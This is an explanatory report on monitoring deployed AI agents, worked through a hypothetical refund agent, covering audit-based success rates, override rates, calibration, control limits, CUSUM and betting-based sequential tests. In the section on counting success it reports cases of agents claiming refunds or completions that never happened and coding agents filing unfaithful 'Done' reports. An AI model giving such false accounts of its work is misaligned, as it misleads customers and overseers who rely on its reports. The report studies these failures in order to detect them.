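# Monitoring deployed AI agents: success gaps, override rates, calibration and rollback time

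## What can be measured while an agent is at work

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, issuing a refund or sending a message. Most agents today consist of a large language model and a harness, a program that passes requests to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. An agent is deployed once it does at least part of its work in live operation, where its mistakes affect real people. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that tools for acting directly (editing files, running code, making payments) rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026.

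Operators of ordinary software monitor whether their servers respond, how quickly, and how often they return errors. Operators of agents need to monitor more than this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates operational monitoring, which checks whether the infrastructure provides a consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system continues to work as intended. Three measurements help show whether an agent is working as intended: the gap between its success in tests and in production, the rate at which people override it, and the calibration of its confidence. A fourth, the time operators need to roll the agent back to an earlier version, affects how much damage it can do when it isn't working as intended.

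A hypothetical agent handles 20,000 refund requests a day for an online shop. It got 95% of requests right in tests before launch but gets 92% right in production, which leaves 1,600 failures a day. The production figure comes from auditors, who check 400 randomly chosen requests a day. Staff also review 2,000 requests a day before the agent acts on them, and they override its decision in 160 of those, or 8%. A server health dashboard would not show the drop in accuracy or the override rate.

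### Tasks, traces and silent failures

A task is one piece of work with a defined input and a criterion of success, in this case a customer's request and the right decision on it. For each task the harness can keep a trace, also called a transcript or trajectory, which records the model's outputs, its tool calls and the intermediate results. What the trace includes depends on the operator's setup. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a standard for such records that is still in development, has fields for the agent's version, the model requested and the model that answered. It requires an error type only if the operation ended in an error, so a refund that goes through to the wrong customer leaves that field empty. Recording the text of the conversation is optional, and a shop that never switches it on can see that a model call took place and how long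 it took, but not what the customer asked for. Srikumar and Nguyen think recording everything is impractical for, say, a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, and they would reserve detailed logs for the riskier deployments.

A conventional program usually emits an error code when it fails. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) contrasts this with agents, whose failures often produce no clear error signal. This happens because a language model returns well-formed text whether the text is right or wrong, and a payment system executes any valid request. For example, the software would process an $80 refund normally even if the policy allowed only $18.

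The fault can also lie in the data the agent reads. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system whose customer-profile service began to time out intermittently. Instead of reporting the failure, the service returned cached or default values. These had the right format but lacked critical fields, and the downstream eligibility rules treated them as complete. Wrong approvals rose for one group of requests while the system logs showed no failures. Engineers could find the problem only by comparing spikes in the service's response time with the shift in decisions. Pandey gives no counts for this case, so it shows how such a failure can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

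*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures into three groups by how they come to light: through an alert within minutes, by discovery within hours to days, or only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review weeks to months later. Of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and postmortems, 53% fell into the third group. This probably overstates the share among all failures, since faults fixed within minutes seldom reach a court. Bajaj also defines one of the six classes of failure, failure of the evaluation itself, as undetected.

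A good trace reveals some failures that the final output hides. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives examples such as endless loops and tools that the agent should have used but did not. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, add cases where an agent reaches the correct answer through an unsafe action. The refund agent, for example, might pay the right amount to the right person without verifying who was asking, and an auditor who looked only at the payment would not notice.

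### Sudden failure and drift

In a sudden failure, the success rate drops within a short time, usually because somebody changed something. Drift is a gradual change in the agent's inputs, environment or behaviour that alters its results. The literature does not always distinguish the two. Bajaj, for example, classifies a provider's unannounced model update as drift, though it can affect results all at once.

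A new model version is the most obvious cause of sudden failure, but the operator may not know that the version has changed. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers of hosted models sometimes update them without an explicit changelog, and they retire versions within twelve to eighteen months of general availability. In a small example from *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from one Claude model passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper attributes the failure to a silent change in the provider's infrastructure, but a single failed test cannot rule out chance, because these systems can behave differently on identical input, as Rao and colleagues note.

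A changed prompt can do the same damage. For example, a line added to shorten the replies may also lead the model to skip a question it used to ask. A new model may interpret an unchanged prompt differently, so *AI Assurance* recommends validating every prompt again when the model changes. Changes to tools can cause errors too. If the shop's order database switches from listing prices in dollars to listing them in cents, every refund will be wrong even though the agent's calls to the database still succeed.

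A change in the mix of requests is harder to notice, because nobody at the shop has changed anything. Suppose the agent gets 96% of ordinary requests right but only 76% of requests about gifts, where the person asking is not the person who paid. If gifts make up 5% of requests, overall success is 95%. If they rise to 20%, it is 92%. The agent is as good as before on each kind of request, and a rerun of the old test suite would still return 95%. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists three channels that recur in the literature: shifts in workload like this one, changes in tools, and changes in the agent's memory and the documents it retrieves. Any of them may also act gradually, as when a store of policy documents goes out of date.

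Large shifts in behaviour are fairly easy to detect. In a simulation in *Recursive Governance* (2026), a monitor with 100 production runs per agent flagged all seven agents whose behaviour the simulation had substantially shifted and none of the other ten. Gradual change takes longer to detect. Pandey puts the lag at one to two weeks for a recommendation system whose output slowly became repetitive, and at several weeks for a ranking system that came to favour clicks over lasting value.

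The remedy also depends on the cause. If a release caused the failure, the operator can revert the release. Reverting doesn't help with a new mix of requests, because the earlier version would face the same mix. If a provider has replaced a hosted model, there may be no earlier version to go back to.

### Three things called success

A success rate depends on what counts as a success. A task may be counted as successful when the agent reports that it has finished, when an automated grader (a language model or program that judges whether the task succeeded) accepts the result, or when somebody verifies the outcome in the world. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference between a report and an outcome with a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

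The agent's own report is the easiest of the three to collect and the least reliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs from a benchmark of simulated customer service, in which a program compares the final state of the database with the state the task required. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with the agent claiming an action that had not taken place, in one case a refund of $686. Such claims ended a little under half of the failed runs in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Because telecom was the only such domain, Advani draws no causal conclusion. If the refund agent resembled the retail agents, about 750 of its 1,600 daily failures would end with a customer who wrongly believes the matter is closed.

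Sometimes the environment misleads the agent. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered test websites so that, in some runs, the server's response indicated success but its data didn't change. Six agents failed 70% of those runs, which they could have rescued by rereading the data before they stopped. Because the researchers rigged the sites, the rate doesn't predict how often agents fail in ordinary use. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of live work by Tang and colleagues, who found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes in 20,574 coding-agent sessions. That is a percentage of the episodes found, not of all sessions.

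An automated grader is an improvement only if it checks the right evidence. Advani gave five language models the traces and asked whether the agent had completed the task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. The graders took confident closing language as a sign of completion. Newer models may do better, but a grader that sees only the trace still has to infer the outcome. Passing tests can also mislead. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its code to a different repository from the one the pull request was tracking, and reported "Done". Graders can also mark a success as a failure. Anthropic describes a model that "failed" a flight-booking test because it had found a better solution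 through a loophole in the policy.

Anthropic's sample grader for a refund task combines a language model, which scores tone and clarity, with programs that check whether the agent verified the customer's identity and whether the refund has the status "processed". The status check comes close to verifying the outcome, but it does not establish that the customer was entitled to the money or that the money arrived. A refund task therefore counts as a success when an auditor has compared the order, the policy and the payment record and found that the right person received the right amount, or rightly received nothing. These audits are slow and labour-intensive, so the shop does them for 400 tasks rather than 20,000. It has little alternative to auditing, because a monitor in production typically has no labelled outcomes to learn from (*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection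 and Attribution*, 2026).

### The four signals

| Signal | Formula | Data needed | When the data arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-success gap | Success rate in pre-launch tests minus audited success rate in production, in percentage points | Test results; a random audit sample | Hours to days after the task |
| Override rate | Reviewed decisions that a person rejects, changes or reverses, divided by all reviewed decisions | A log of each review and its result | Minutes |
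| Calibration (expected calibration error) | For each band of confidence, the distance between mean stated confidence and observed success, averaged with each band weighted by its number of tasks | A stated confidence and a checked outcome for the same task | After many checked outcomes |
| Rollback time | Time when the earlier version handles all traffic minus time of the decision to revert | Timestamps from a drill or an incident | Only when a drill or incident takes place |

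The refund agent's task-success gap is 95 − 92 = 3 percentage points. At 20,000 tasks a day, that is 600 more failures than the shop expected from the tests. On an average day, the audit includes about 32 of the 1,600 failures, and its result moves by a percentage point or two from day to day by chance alone. The result also arrives late, because an auditor needs time to compare the records and a card refund can take days to reach the customer's account.

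The override rate is 160 ÷ 2,000 = 8%. The agent's failure rate in production is also 8%, but the match is a coincidence. Staff may reject a correct decision or approve a wrong one, and if the shop sends them mainly large or unusual claims, it can learn little from their verdicts about the other 18,000 tasks. Auditors must score the agent's own decision rather than the refund finally paid, or they would credit the agent with its reviewers' corrections. The override rate is useful because the shop has it within minutes, long before the first audit result. Pandey describes a system that skipped part of its data retrieval under heavy load while response times and error rates stayed within their limits. Comparing the spikes in load with measures of decision quality, including the override rate, exposed the fault.

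Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate observed at that confidence. If the refund agent states 90% confidence in a thousand decisions, about 900 of them should be right. No single task can show whether the agent is well calibrated, and a useful estimate may take weeks, because dividing 400 audits a day into ten confidence bands leaves few cases in some bands, perhaps only a handful at low confidence. An agent that succeeded on 92% of tasks and stated 92% confidence for every one would have an expected calibration error of zero, but its stated confidence would not help the shop choose which tasks to send to staff.

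Unlike the other measures, rollback time can't be learned from normal operation. A shop that has never reverted its agent does not know how long reverting takes, even if it has a plan for doing so. Rollback time also excludes the detection delay, which is the time from the start of a fault until the operator knows of it, and the time the operator then spends deciding what to do. If requests arrive evenly, the refund agent handles about 830 an hour, so each hour spent on detection, decision or rollback exposes about that many more customers to the fault. Restoring the old version does not recover refunds that the agent has already paid.

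To act on these numbers, an operator needs to compare them with a baseline or a threshold. A baseline is the set of values a signal takes while the agent is known to work properly. A threshold is the value at which a stated response is due. The response might be a page, which is an alert that calls a person to act at once, at any hour. A problem that can wait might instead be left for the sprint review, a team's regular planning meeting, held every one to four weeks.

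The sensible baseline for the refund agent's audited success rate is 92%, provided the shop has examined the gap from the 95% test result and accepted it. An alert set at 95% would have gone off on the first day and on most days since. Recalculating the baseline every week from the latest figures is risky, because the baseline would follow any slow decline and no week would look much worse than the one before.

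## Statistical theory: setting thresholds for a given volume of tasks

A threshold has to distinguish a real fall in success from chance variation in the daily audit. This variation depends mainly on how many requests the auditors check, so the shop can calculate it before setting any alert.

### The three-standard-error limit

Give each audited request a score of 1 if the agent got it right and 0 if it did not. If p is the true success rate, the average score is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², and this simplifies to p(1 − p). Adding up n independent scores multiplies the variance by n, and dividing the total by n to get a rate divides the variance by n². The success rate therefore has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation:

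standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For the refund agent, with 92% success and 400 audits a day, the standard error of the daily success rate is √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 400) = 0.0136, or 1.36 percentage points.

A control limit is a threshold set a fixed number of standard errors from the baseline. Factories have long used three, and University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*, a guide to charts for proportions, also uses three in its formula, p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n). The refund agent's lower limit is 92 − 3 × 1.36 = 87.9%, so a day's success rate falls below it if auditors find 49 or more failures. Under the normal distribution (the bell curve that sample averages tend to follow), an agent still performing at baseline falls below this limit on a given day with probability 0.00135, or about once in two years. The exact binomial probability is nearer 0.002, or once in sixteen months.

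The limit is much better at avoiding false alarms than at catching moderate faults. If true success falls to 89%, the audited rate will usually stay above the 87.9% limit, and the alert will go off on only about one day in four. The shop would wait a little over four days on average for an alert, and at 600 extra failures a day, it would get about 2,500 more requests wrong by then. If the shop knew the outcome of all 20,000 requests, the standard error would be 0.19 points and the limit would be 91.4%, only 0.6 points below the baseline. The same fall would then trigger the alert on the first day.

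The formula works for any proportion. For the override rate, with 2,000 reviews and a baseline of 8%, the standard error is 0.61 points and the limits are 6.2% and 9.8%. The lower limit is useful here too, because a sudden drop in overrides may mean that staff have stopped reading the cases. Calibration is harder to monitor, because a band of decisions with 90% stated confidence and 40 audits a day has a standard error of 4.7 points, which would put its daily limit 14 points from 90%.

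The baseline also has sampling error. If the shop took its 92% from a single day's audit, the difference between that day and any later one would have a standard error of 1.9 points, so limits of three times 1.36 points would be too tight. A baseline from thirty days of audits has a standard error of 0.25 points, which is small enough to ignore.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If one faulty policy document causes forty failures in an afternoon, daily rates will vary more than the formula predicts. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that, because of such dependence, a monitor of language models may need to look for changes in how likely each outcome is given the earlier ones. It also cites work by Helm and colleagues on multi-agent systems, where a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn.

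### Many series and small counts

A shop that breaks its results down by ten kinds of request and ten countries has 100 series to watch. If it checks each one every hour, it makes 2,400 checks a day. With a false-alarm chance of 0.00135 per check, it can expect 2,400 × 0.00135 ≈ 3.2 false alarms a day while nothing is wrong. Staff who investigate three false alarms a day will probably start to ignore the alerts.

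The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day at 5%, the shop would allow each check 0.05 ÷ 2,400, or about 0.00002, which puts the limit at 4.1 standard errors. But the shop would then miss more faults. On the daily audit, a fall to 89% would trigger an alarm on one day in twenty instead of one in four. Keeping the original limit and waiting for two breaches in a row isn't much better, since a fall to 89% would then take about three weeks to trigger an alarm.

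Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni. It ranks the results of all the checks and limits the expected share of alarms that are false, which helps when many series go wrong together. But in an hour when nothing is wrong, every alarm is false, so the procedure is as strict as Bonferroni. A team that ran it hourly at 5% would still have a false alarm in about one hour in twenty, or 1.2 hours a day.

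Hourly checks also produce too many false alarms. Four hundred audits a day are about 17 an hour, with 1.4 expected failures. The normal distribution approximates such small counts poorly, because the number of failures cannot go below zero but can occasionally be large. eCampusOntario's statistics textbook requires at least five expected successes and five expected failures. With 17 audits, the three-standard-error limit is a 72% success rate, so five failures trigger an alarm. The exact binomial probability of five or more failures is 0.9%, almost seven times the intended 0.135%, so a false alarm would come every four or five days instead of once a month. A hundred such series would produce more than 20 false alarms a day.

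The shop can avoid this by setting the hourly threshold as a count of failures and calculating its probability with the binomial distribution. The probability of six or more failures in 17 tasks is 0.0015, close to the intended value. But six failures in 17 tasks is a success rate of 65%, so an hourly check can detect only a very large drop.

### Adding up small falls: the CUSUM chart

A daily limit treats each day separately, so ten days in a row at 90.5% would not breach it, even though together they would be strong evidence that something had changed. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, instead keeps a running total of the shortfalls.

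To build one, the shop first chooses the smallest fall it wants to catch quickly, say one point. Each day it subtracts the audited success rate and half the chosen fall (0.5 points) from the baseline, then adds the result to the running sum. If the sum goes below zero, the shop resets it to zero so that good weeks can't hide a later fault. The alert goes off when the sum passes a limit h.

| Day | Audited success | 92 − success − 0.5 | Running sum |
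|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 93.0% | −1.5 | 0 (reset) |
| 3 | 90.5% | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 89.5% | +2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 91.25% | +0.25 | 3.25 |

While the agent is healthy, the allowance lowers the sum by half a point a day on average. After the agent's performance falls by one point, the sum rises by half a point a day.

SAS, a maker of statistical software, describes the usual way to choose h: decide how long the chart should run between false alarms, and look up or calculate the limit that achieves it. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses an approximation by David Siegmund for the average wait until an alarm:

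average wait = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ 2Δ²

Here Δ is the average daily change in the sum, measured in standard errors, and b is h, also in standard errors, plus 1.166. For the refund agent, half a point is 0.369 standard errors and h is 8.2 points, or 6.07 standard errors, so b is 7.24. A healthy agent has Δ = −0.369, and the formula gives a false alarm every 741 days, the same as the nominal rate for the daily limit. After a one-point fall, Δ is +0.369 and the average wait for an alarm is 16 days.

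| True success rate | Average wait, daily limit | Average wait, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 91.5% | 5 months | 7 weeks |
| 91% | 2 months | 16 days |
| 89% | 4 days | 4 days |
| 87% | 1 to 2 days | 2 days |

A one-point fall adds 200 failures a day, so the CUSUM detects it after about 3,200 extra failures and the daily limit after about 12,000. The CUSUM loses this advantage for large falls, and a team can reasonably run both. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) gives an example where a CUSUM signals a change long before a chart with a fixed limit.

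The chart can also process one audit at a time. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes this version, the Bernoulli CUSUM, for hospitals checking whether more patients are having bad outcomes. Each result adds the logarithm of its probability at the worse rate divided by its probability at the baseline rate. For the refund agent and a one-point fall, a failure adds ln(0.09 ÷ 0.08) = 0.118 and a success subtracts 0.011. The shop no longer has to wait for the end of the day, and small hourly counts are no longer a problem. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single agent run, adding up how surprising the agent's behaviour is on several measures.

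*Many Steps into One* (2026) traces the proof that CUSUM is optimal to Lorden in 1971 and Moustakides in 1986. CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule with the same average time between false alarms, provided the shop knows the success rate before and after the change. In practice nobody knows the rate after the change. If success falls by only a quarter of a point, the half-point allowance is larger than the fall, so the sum keeps drifting towards zero and an alarm takes about five months.

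### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst checks the data once, after a number of observations fixed in advance. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the usual confidence intervals are no longer valid when the analyst can stop at any moment, as with a dashboard. If the shop ran a 5% test on each day's audit for thirty days, it would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. The three-standard-error limit raises fewer false alarms, but the nominal chance of at least one over a year is still 39%.

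Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a common method on scores from a language model that graded answers to user prompts. The method compares a rolling average with its baseline at the 5% level after every new observation. It raised a false alarm in 75% of 60 streams in which nothing had changed, and in 67% on a second dataset, of text summaries.

*WATCH* (2025), which presents a method for monitoring deployed models, traces statistical work on this problem to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945. After each observation, Wald's test calculates how likely the result is under one hypothesis relative to the other and multiplies that ratio into a running product. The test stops when the product is large or small enough.

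A bet shows why the upper threshold stays valid even when it is checked after every audit. Suppose an auditor starts with $1 and bets on each audit that the agent's success rate has fallen from 92% to 89%. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.11 ÷ 0.08 = 1.375, and each success multiplies it by 0.89 ÷ 0.92 = 0.967. If the success rate is still 92%, the average multiplier is 0.08 × 1.375 + 0.92 × 0.967 = 1, so the game is fair. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that a fair game has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever turning $1 into $100. The shop can therefore check the balance after every audit and raise the alarm at $100, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the success rate has dropped to 89%, the balance reaches $100 after about 830 audits, or two days.

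This simple bet works badly if the success rate falls less than expected. At 91% success, the balance shrinks on average, and the auditor will probably never reach $100. The bet also works badly if the fault comes late. After thirty good days, the $1 has shrunk so far that it takes about a month of faulty operation to recover and reach the threshold.

Newer methods address the first weakness by adjusting the size of each bet to the results so far, which keeps the game fair as long as the auditor sets each bet before seeing its result. The second can be addressed by restarting the test. A Bernoulli CUSUM is the logarithm of such a balance, reset to zero whenever it would fall below zero, but resetting removes the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe another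 way to restart, which comes from Lorden. The operator starts a new test at every time step and raises the alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a false-alarm chance of δ, false alarms come on average at least 1/δ steps apart.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test compares error rates before and after deployment. It computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate from the pre-launch tests and a lower bound on the production error rate that stays valid at every check. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance the operator chooses, which lets the operator ignore changes that do little harm. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, several distortions left a network's accuracy roughly intact, and only one, shifting the digits, consistently did enough damage to raise an alarm. An alert on any change in the inputs would have gone off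 for the harmless distortions too.

The guarantee makes the test less sensitive. In a simulation with 1,000 pre-launch examples, uncertainty in the test result added about 2.5 points to the alarm threshold, and the tolerance added another 5. An alarm therefore required the lower bound on production error to exceed the measured test error by about 7.5 points. The refund agent's gap was 3 points, so it would not have set off the alarm.

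An operator could instead keep the ordinary test and correct it for repeated checks. Since monitoring has no fixed end, the operator would have to divide the allowed error among an unlimited number of checks, for example by giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. The tenth check would then get less than a thousandth. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that with this division the intervals did not get narrower as data accumulated. A slower division did better, but its intervals were still wider than those of the betting method. The correction is inefficient because it ignores how much data successive checks share.

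Li also compared a betting method with Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM. With a threshold set on streams without drift, Page–Hinkley kept false alarms to 8% but detected a subtle change in the grading model in only 8% of runs. The betting method detected the change in 97% of runs, with 3% false alarms. Li designed the betting method, and all 60 runs reuse the same 1,498 items, so the results justify trying such methods but only weakly support abandoning CUSUM.

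*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) reports that researchers have applied tests of this family to calibration and fairness as well as accuracy. These tests can also run within a single task. In E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues summarised in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a second model scores the agent after every step. The method raises an alarm once the scores so far are 1/α times as likely for a failing run as for a successful one, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

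### Faults in a small share of tasks

A severe fault can barely change the overall success rate. Suppose a bug cuts the agent's success rate from 92% to 46% on one kind of request that makes up 0.8% of the total. The overall rate falls by only 0.008 × 46 = 0.37 percentage points. This pattern also occurs in real incidents.

To have an 80% chance (statisticians call this 80% power) of breaching the three-standard-error limit, the fall must be larger than three standard errors at the old rate plus 0.84 standard errors at the new one. A single score has a standard deviation of 0.271 at 92% success and 0.277 at 91.63%. The number of audits is therefore:

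n = ((3 × 0.271 + 0.84 × 0.277) ÷ 0.00368)² ≈ 80,000

At 400 audits a day, that takes 200 days, during which the bug causes some 15,000 extra failures.

If the shop charts this kind of request separately, it needs 11 audits. The probability of five or more failures in 11 rises from about 0.1% at the baseline success rate of 92% to 81% after the bug. A random audit of 400 requests includes about three of this kind a day, so the 11 audits take three or four days.

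Monitoring segments separately brings back the problem of many series, though its effect is modest for a fault this severe. If the shop divides its traffic into 125 equal segments and applies the Bonferroni correction, the alarm threshold for each is nine failures in 20 audits, which take about six days. Even without the correction, a milder fault, such as a fall from 92% to 82% in one segment, takes about 130 audits, or forty days, to detect. The shop could audit more requests from the segments where mistakes are most expensive, as long as it weights the results by each segment's true share when it calculates the overall rate.

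The other drawback is that somebody has to choose the right segments beforehand. If the bug affects one type of payment card and the shop divides its requests by country, each country will show about the same 0.37-point fall, with far fewer audits to detect it. When the number of charts is limited, two or three overlapping divisions, such as request type, country and tool, are probably better than one very fine division.

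Li's experiments show the same effect. Li lowered quality in one topic on one measure and monitored 30 combinations of topic and measure separately, each with a threshold 30 times as strict as a single test would need. A test on the pooled scores never detected the mild version of the fault, even when a strong model graded 30% of the items. The separate tests did detect it, but missed it in a substantial share of runs.

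### Correcting for grader error

Automated grading could give the shop a verdict on all 20,000 requests, but graders make mistakes. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of good results and wrongly accepts 20% of bad ones. If the true success rate is p, the grader reports

reported rate = 0.95p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.75p

At 92% true success, it reports 89%. If true success falls to 80%, it reports 80%. A fall of 12 points therefore looks like a fall of 9. Solving for p gives the correction:

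true rate = (reported rate − 0.20) ÷ 0.75

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula divides by the difference between the rates at which the grader accepts good and bad results. If those rates were equal, the divisor would be zero and the grader would provide no information.

The correction enlarges random error along with the signal. With 20,000 graded requests, the reported rate has a standard error of 0.22 points, which becomes 0.30 after division by 0.75. The control limit is then 0.9 points below the baseline, compared with 4.1 points for the human audit. But the shop has to estimate the two acceptance rates from audited requests, and bad results are scarce. A week of audits contains about 224 of them, so the estimated 20% acceptance rate for bad results has a standard error of 2.7 points. As long as the grader stays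 the same, errors in these estimates mostly shift the whole series up or down and do little harm to comparisons over time.

A change in the grader is more dangerous. If a new version accepts 92% of good results instead of 95%, the reported rate drops from 89% to 86.2%. The old correction would then give an estimated true rate of 88.3%, and the shop would conclude that the agent's success rate had fallen by almost four points when it had not changed.

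Li keeps a fixed set of items that people have already graded and has the current grader re-mark some of them at regular intervals. Since the items never change, only a change in the grader can shift its marks. In a test with 200 items and one re-marking for every five new answers, Li told the grader to be stricter, and the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. Frequent re-marking was essential, because otherwise the main alarm went off long before the fixed items had provided enough evidence. This happened in a test that used a larger artificial change, with 50 items and one re-marking for every twenty answers, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

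The refund shop could keep 200 audited cases, each with its order, policy and payment record, and feed a few dozen to the grader every day. It would have to replace cases when the refund policy changes, because the human verdicts would be out of date.

### From 500 tasks a day to a million

The standard error depends on the number of checked outcomes and hardly at all on the number of tasks. An operator that audits 400 of its million daily tasks gets the same 87.9% limit as the refund shop. The table assumes that each operator audits 2% of its tasks and has a 92% baseline.

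| Tasks a day | Audits a day | Daily limit from audits | Daily limit with every outcome known | Average wait for a one-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 5 failures in 10 | 88.4% | 6 months (CUSUM) |
| 20,000 | 400 | 87.9% | 91.4% | 16 days (CUSUM) |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 91.4% | 91.9% | 1 day (daily limit) |

At 500 tasks a day, ten audits a day are too few for a percentage limit, and a limit on the exact count catches only a very large fall in the success rate. The operator could pool a month of audits, which gives 300 results and a limit of 87.3%, or run a Bernoulli CUSUM. Auditing a larger share of tasks helps far more. If the operator checked all 500, a CUSUM would catch a one-point fall in about two weeks. But a one-point fall at this volume is only five extra failures a day, so the operator may decide it doesn't need to catch one quickly.

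At a million tasks a day, sampling error is tiny, and most of the variation in the success rate comes from ordinary changes in the traffic. With every outcome known, the limit lies 0.08 points below the baseline. The agent gets 76% of gift requests right, against 96% of other requests. If gift requests rise from 20% to 21% of the total, overall success falls by 0.2 points, more than twice the distance to the limit. A large operator should therefore estimate the normal spread from its own daily results and set a tolerance like Podkopaev and Ramdas's. For example, it might act when success falls by half a point, which means 5,000 extra failures a day.

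A fixed default from a software vendor cannot suit all three operators. An alert for any fall of two points would be reasonable for the largest, but the refund shop would get a false alarm about every two weeks. The smallest operator, with ten audits a day, would get one whenever auditors found two failures, which happens on about one day in five.

### A simulation of trajectory drift

All these limits depend on outcomes, which arrive late. *Recursive Governance* instead sets a threshold on the agent's stated reasoning. A language model converts the reasoning from each run into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor compares the average vector of approved test runs with the average of the latest 100 production runs, using a distance that is zero when the two point in the same direction. In simulation, the monitor flagged all seven altered agents and none of the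 ten others.

This distance has no simple formula for its standard error, so the paper estimates its chance variation by resampling. It draws an artificial baseline and an artificial production window from the approved runs 1,000 times and measures the distance between them each time. For the most critical agents, it sets the threshold so that 5% of these distances exceed it. A distance above the threshold but no more than 1.5 times it triggers human review, and a larger one takes the agent out of service.

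The sample sizes in this procedure have to match those in production, because the variation depends on 1/n for each sample. A baseline of 500 runs and a window of 100 give 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. Splitting the 500 approved runs into two halves and measuring the distance between them underestimates the variation, because two halves of 250 give only 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. In the simulation, this shortcut flagged healthy agents about 90% of the time instead of 5%. The refund shop would make the same kind of mistake if it used the spread of weekly success rates to judge daily ones.

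With the matched threshold, the ten unaltered agents scored between 0.6 and 0.9 times the threshold and the seven altered ones between 3.3 and 8.3 times. The gap is this wide because the agents were simulated as random vectors around a chosen direction, and the program then moved seven of them a long way. The result confirms that the arithmetic works under its own assumptions, but it cannot show how much a real agent's reasoning varies from week to week, how soon the monitor would detect a gradual change, or whether a change in reasoning leads to wrong refunds. Even if the agents were real, ten healthy ones would be too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a monitor that wrongly flagged one healthy agent in four would still pass all ten about 6% of the time.

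The paper warns that real production runs may be correlated over time, which would make the threshold too tight. It also warns that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Evidence from live systems is rare for monitoring methods in general. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a method or tool, nine evaluate it in live production and 45 contain no formal evaluation.

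## Controlled experiments on the gap between test and production success

The refund agent handled 95% of requests correctly in tests and handles 92% correctly in production. Customers write less tidily than test authors, payment systems time out, and the mix of requests is different from the one in the tests. These causes are hard to separate using production data alone, because they all act at once. In a controlled experiment, researchers can change one condition and hold the rest fixed.

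### Repeated runs, reworded requests and broken tools

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. From GAIA, they used the 165 validation questions, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, and a program checks whether the agent left the database in the correct state. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24.

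Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. Where a model allowed it, the team set its temperature (the setting that controls randomness in the choice of words) to zero, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. The team then changed the conditions in three ways:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, but with all the original information.
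- **Environment.** A program changed the format of data and tools without changing their meaning. A departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", for example.
- **Faults.** A program selected 20% of calls for a fault, most often a timeout or a server error.

The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, when a call is selected for a fault, the program itself retries it up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so an error reaches the agent on only about 2% of all calls.

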